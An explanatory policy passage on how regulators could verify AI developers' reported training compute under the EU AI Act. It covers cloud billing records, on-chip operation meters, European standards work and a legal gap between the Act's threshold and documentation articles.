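Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep detailed records for billing. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the bills show that it rented 20,000 H100s for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer may have a good explanation, such as experiments or a second model, but the regulator would know to ask for one.

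Billing records give only an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, because they do not show what each operation was for. Software can help separate AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against a customer trying to disguise the work. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies or use its own chips.

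The EU faces a further difficulty because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. This would help honest developers with borderline models, but dishonest developers would not take part.

Chips could in principle count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were built for debugging, and a chip's owner may be able to alter them. One proposal for a more secure meter would add 10,000 small circuits to each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors in each. Together they would use less than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.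 If work had begun in April 2026, they would be widespread some time between late 2031 and early 2034.

Even a perfect meter would count operations that the rules exclude. In the test case above, it would show 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations, and somebody would still have to subtract the repeated calculations and the safety tests.

| Candidate | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| written procedure with test cases | misread rules and faulty software | false records |
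| several estimators for one run | unclear rules | mistakes that all the estimators make |
| reporting by both methods | wrong token counts or running times | a stage missing from both estimates |
| cloud companies' records | unexplained chip-hours | work on the developer's own chips |
| meters on chips | operations missing from the developer's records | which operations belong to the model |

Employees can reveal what these checks would miss, such as a second set of records. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues also recommend secure channels for such reports.

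### European standards work in 2026

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for the AI Act, but not yet for counting compute. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025) reports that the Commission asked them for standards covering the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, and that drafting was behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up drafting (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). In July 2026, they adopted EN 18286:2026, a standard for how a company manages quality, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The year in the standard's name identifies the version, as the date would for a procedure for counting compute.

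The Commission has postponed standards for general-purpose models, where a method for counting training compute would belong. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the code of practice first, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, the largest training runs by then would use hundreds of times as much compute as in 2026.

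Who drafts a standard also matters, because developers have the most expertise but gain from a low count. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness in how standards bodies develop AI standards. A compute standard would need the same openness, because outsiders should be able to see who proposed leaving something out of the count.

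The Commission could act sooner by attaching test cases to a delegated act under Article 53(5), whose stated aim is "comparable and verifiable documentation" (myctrl.tools, *Article 53.5*).

Both routes have the same legal weakness. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. For general-purpose models, this applies to the providers' duties in Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter V, but the 10²⁵ threshold is in Section 1. Article 53(5) likewise concerns the documentation of compute, not the classification of models.

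A provider could therefore use the official method for its documentation and argue that a different count applies to the threshold. A court would probably be reluctant to accept two totals for one model, but the Act does not expressly rule this out. The clearest solution would be for Article 51 to name the dated procedure beside the number. If the Commission's power to amend the threshold does not cover that change, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.
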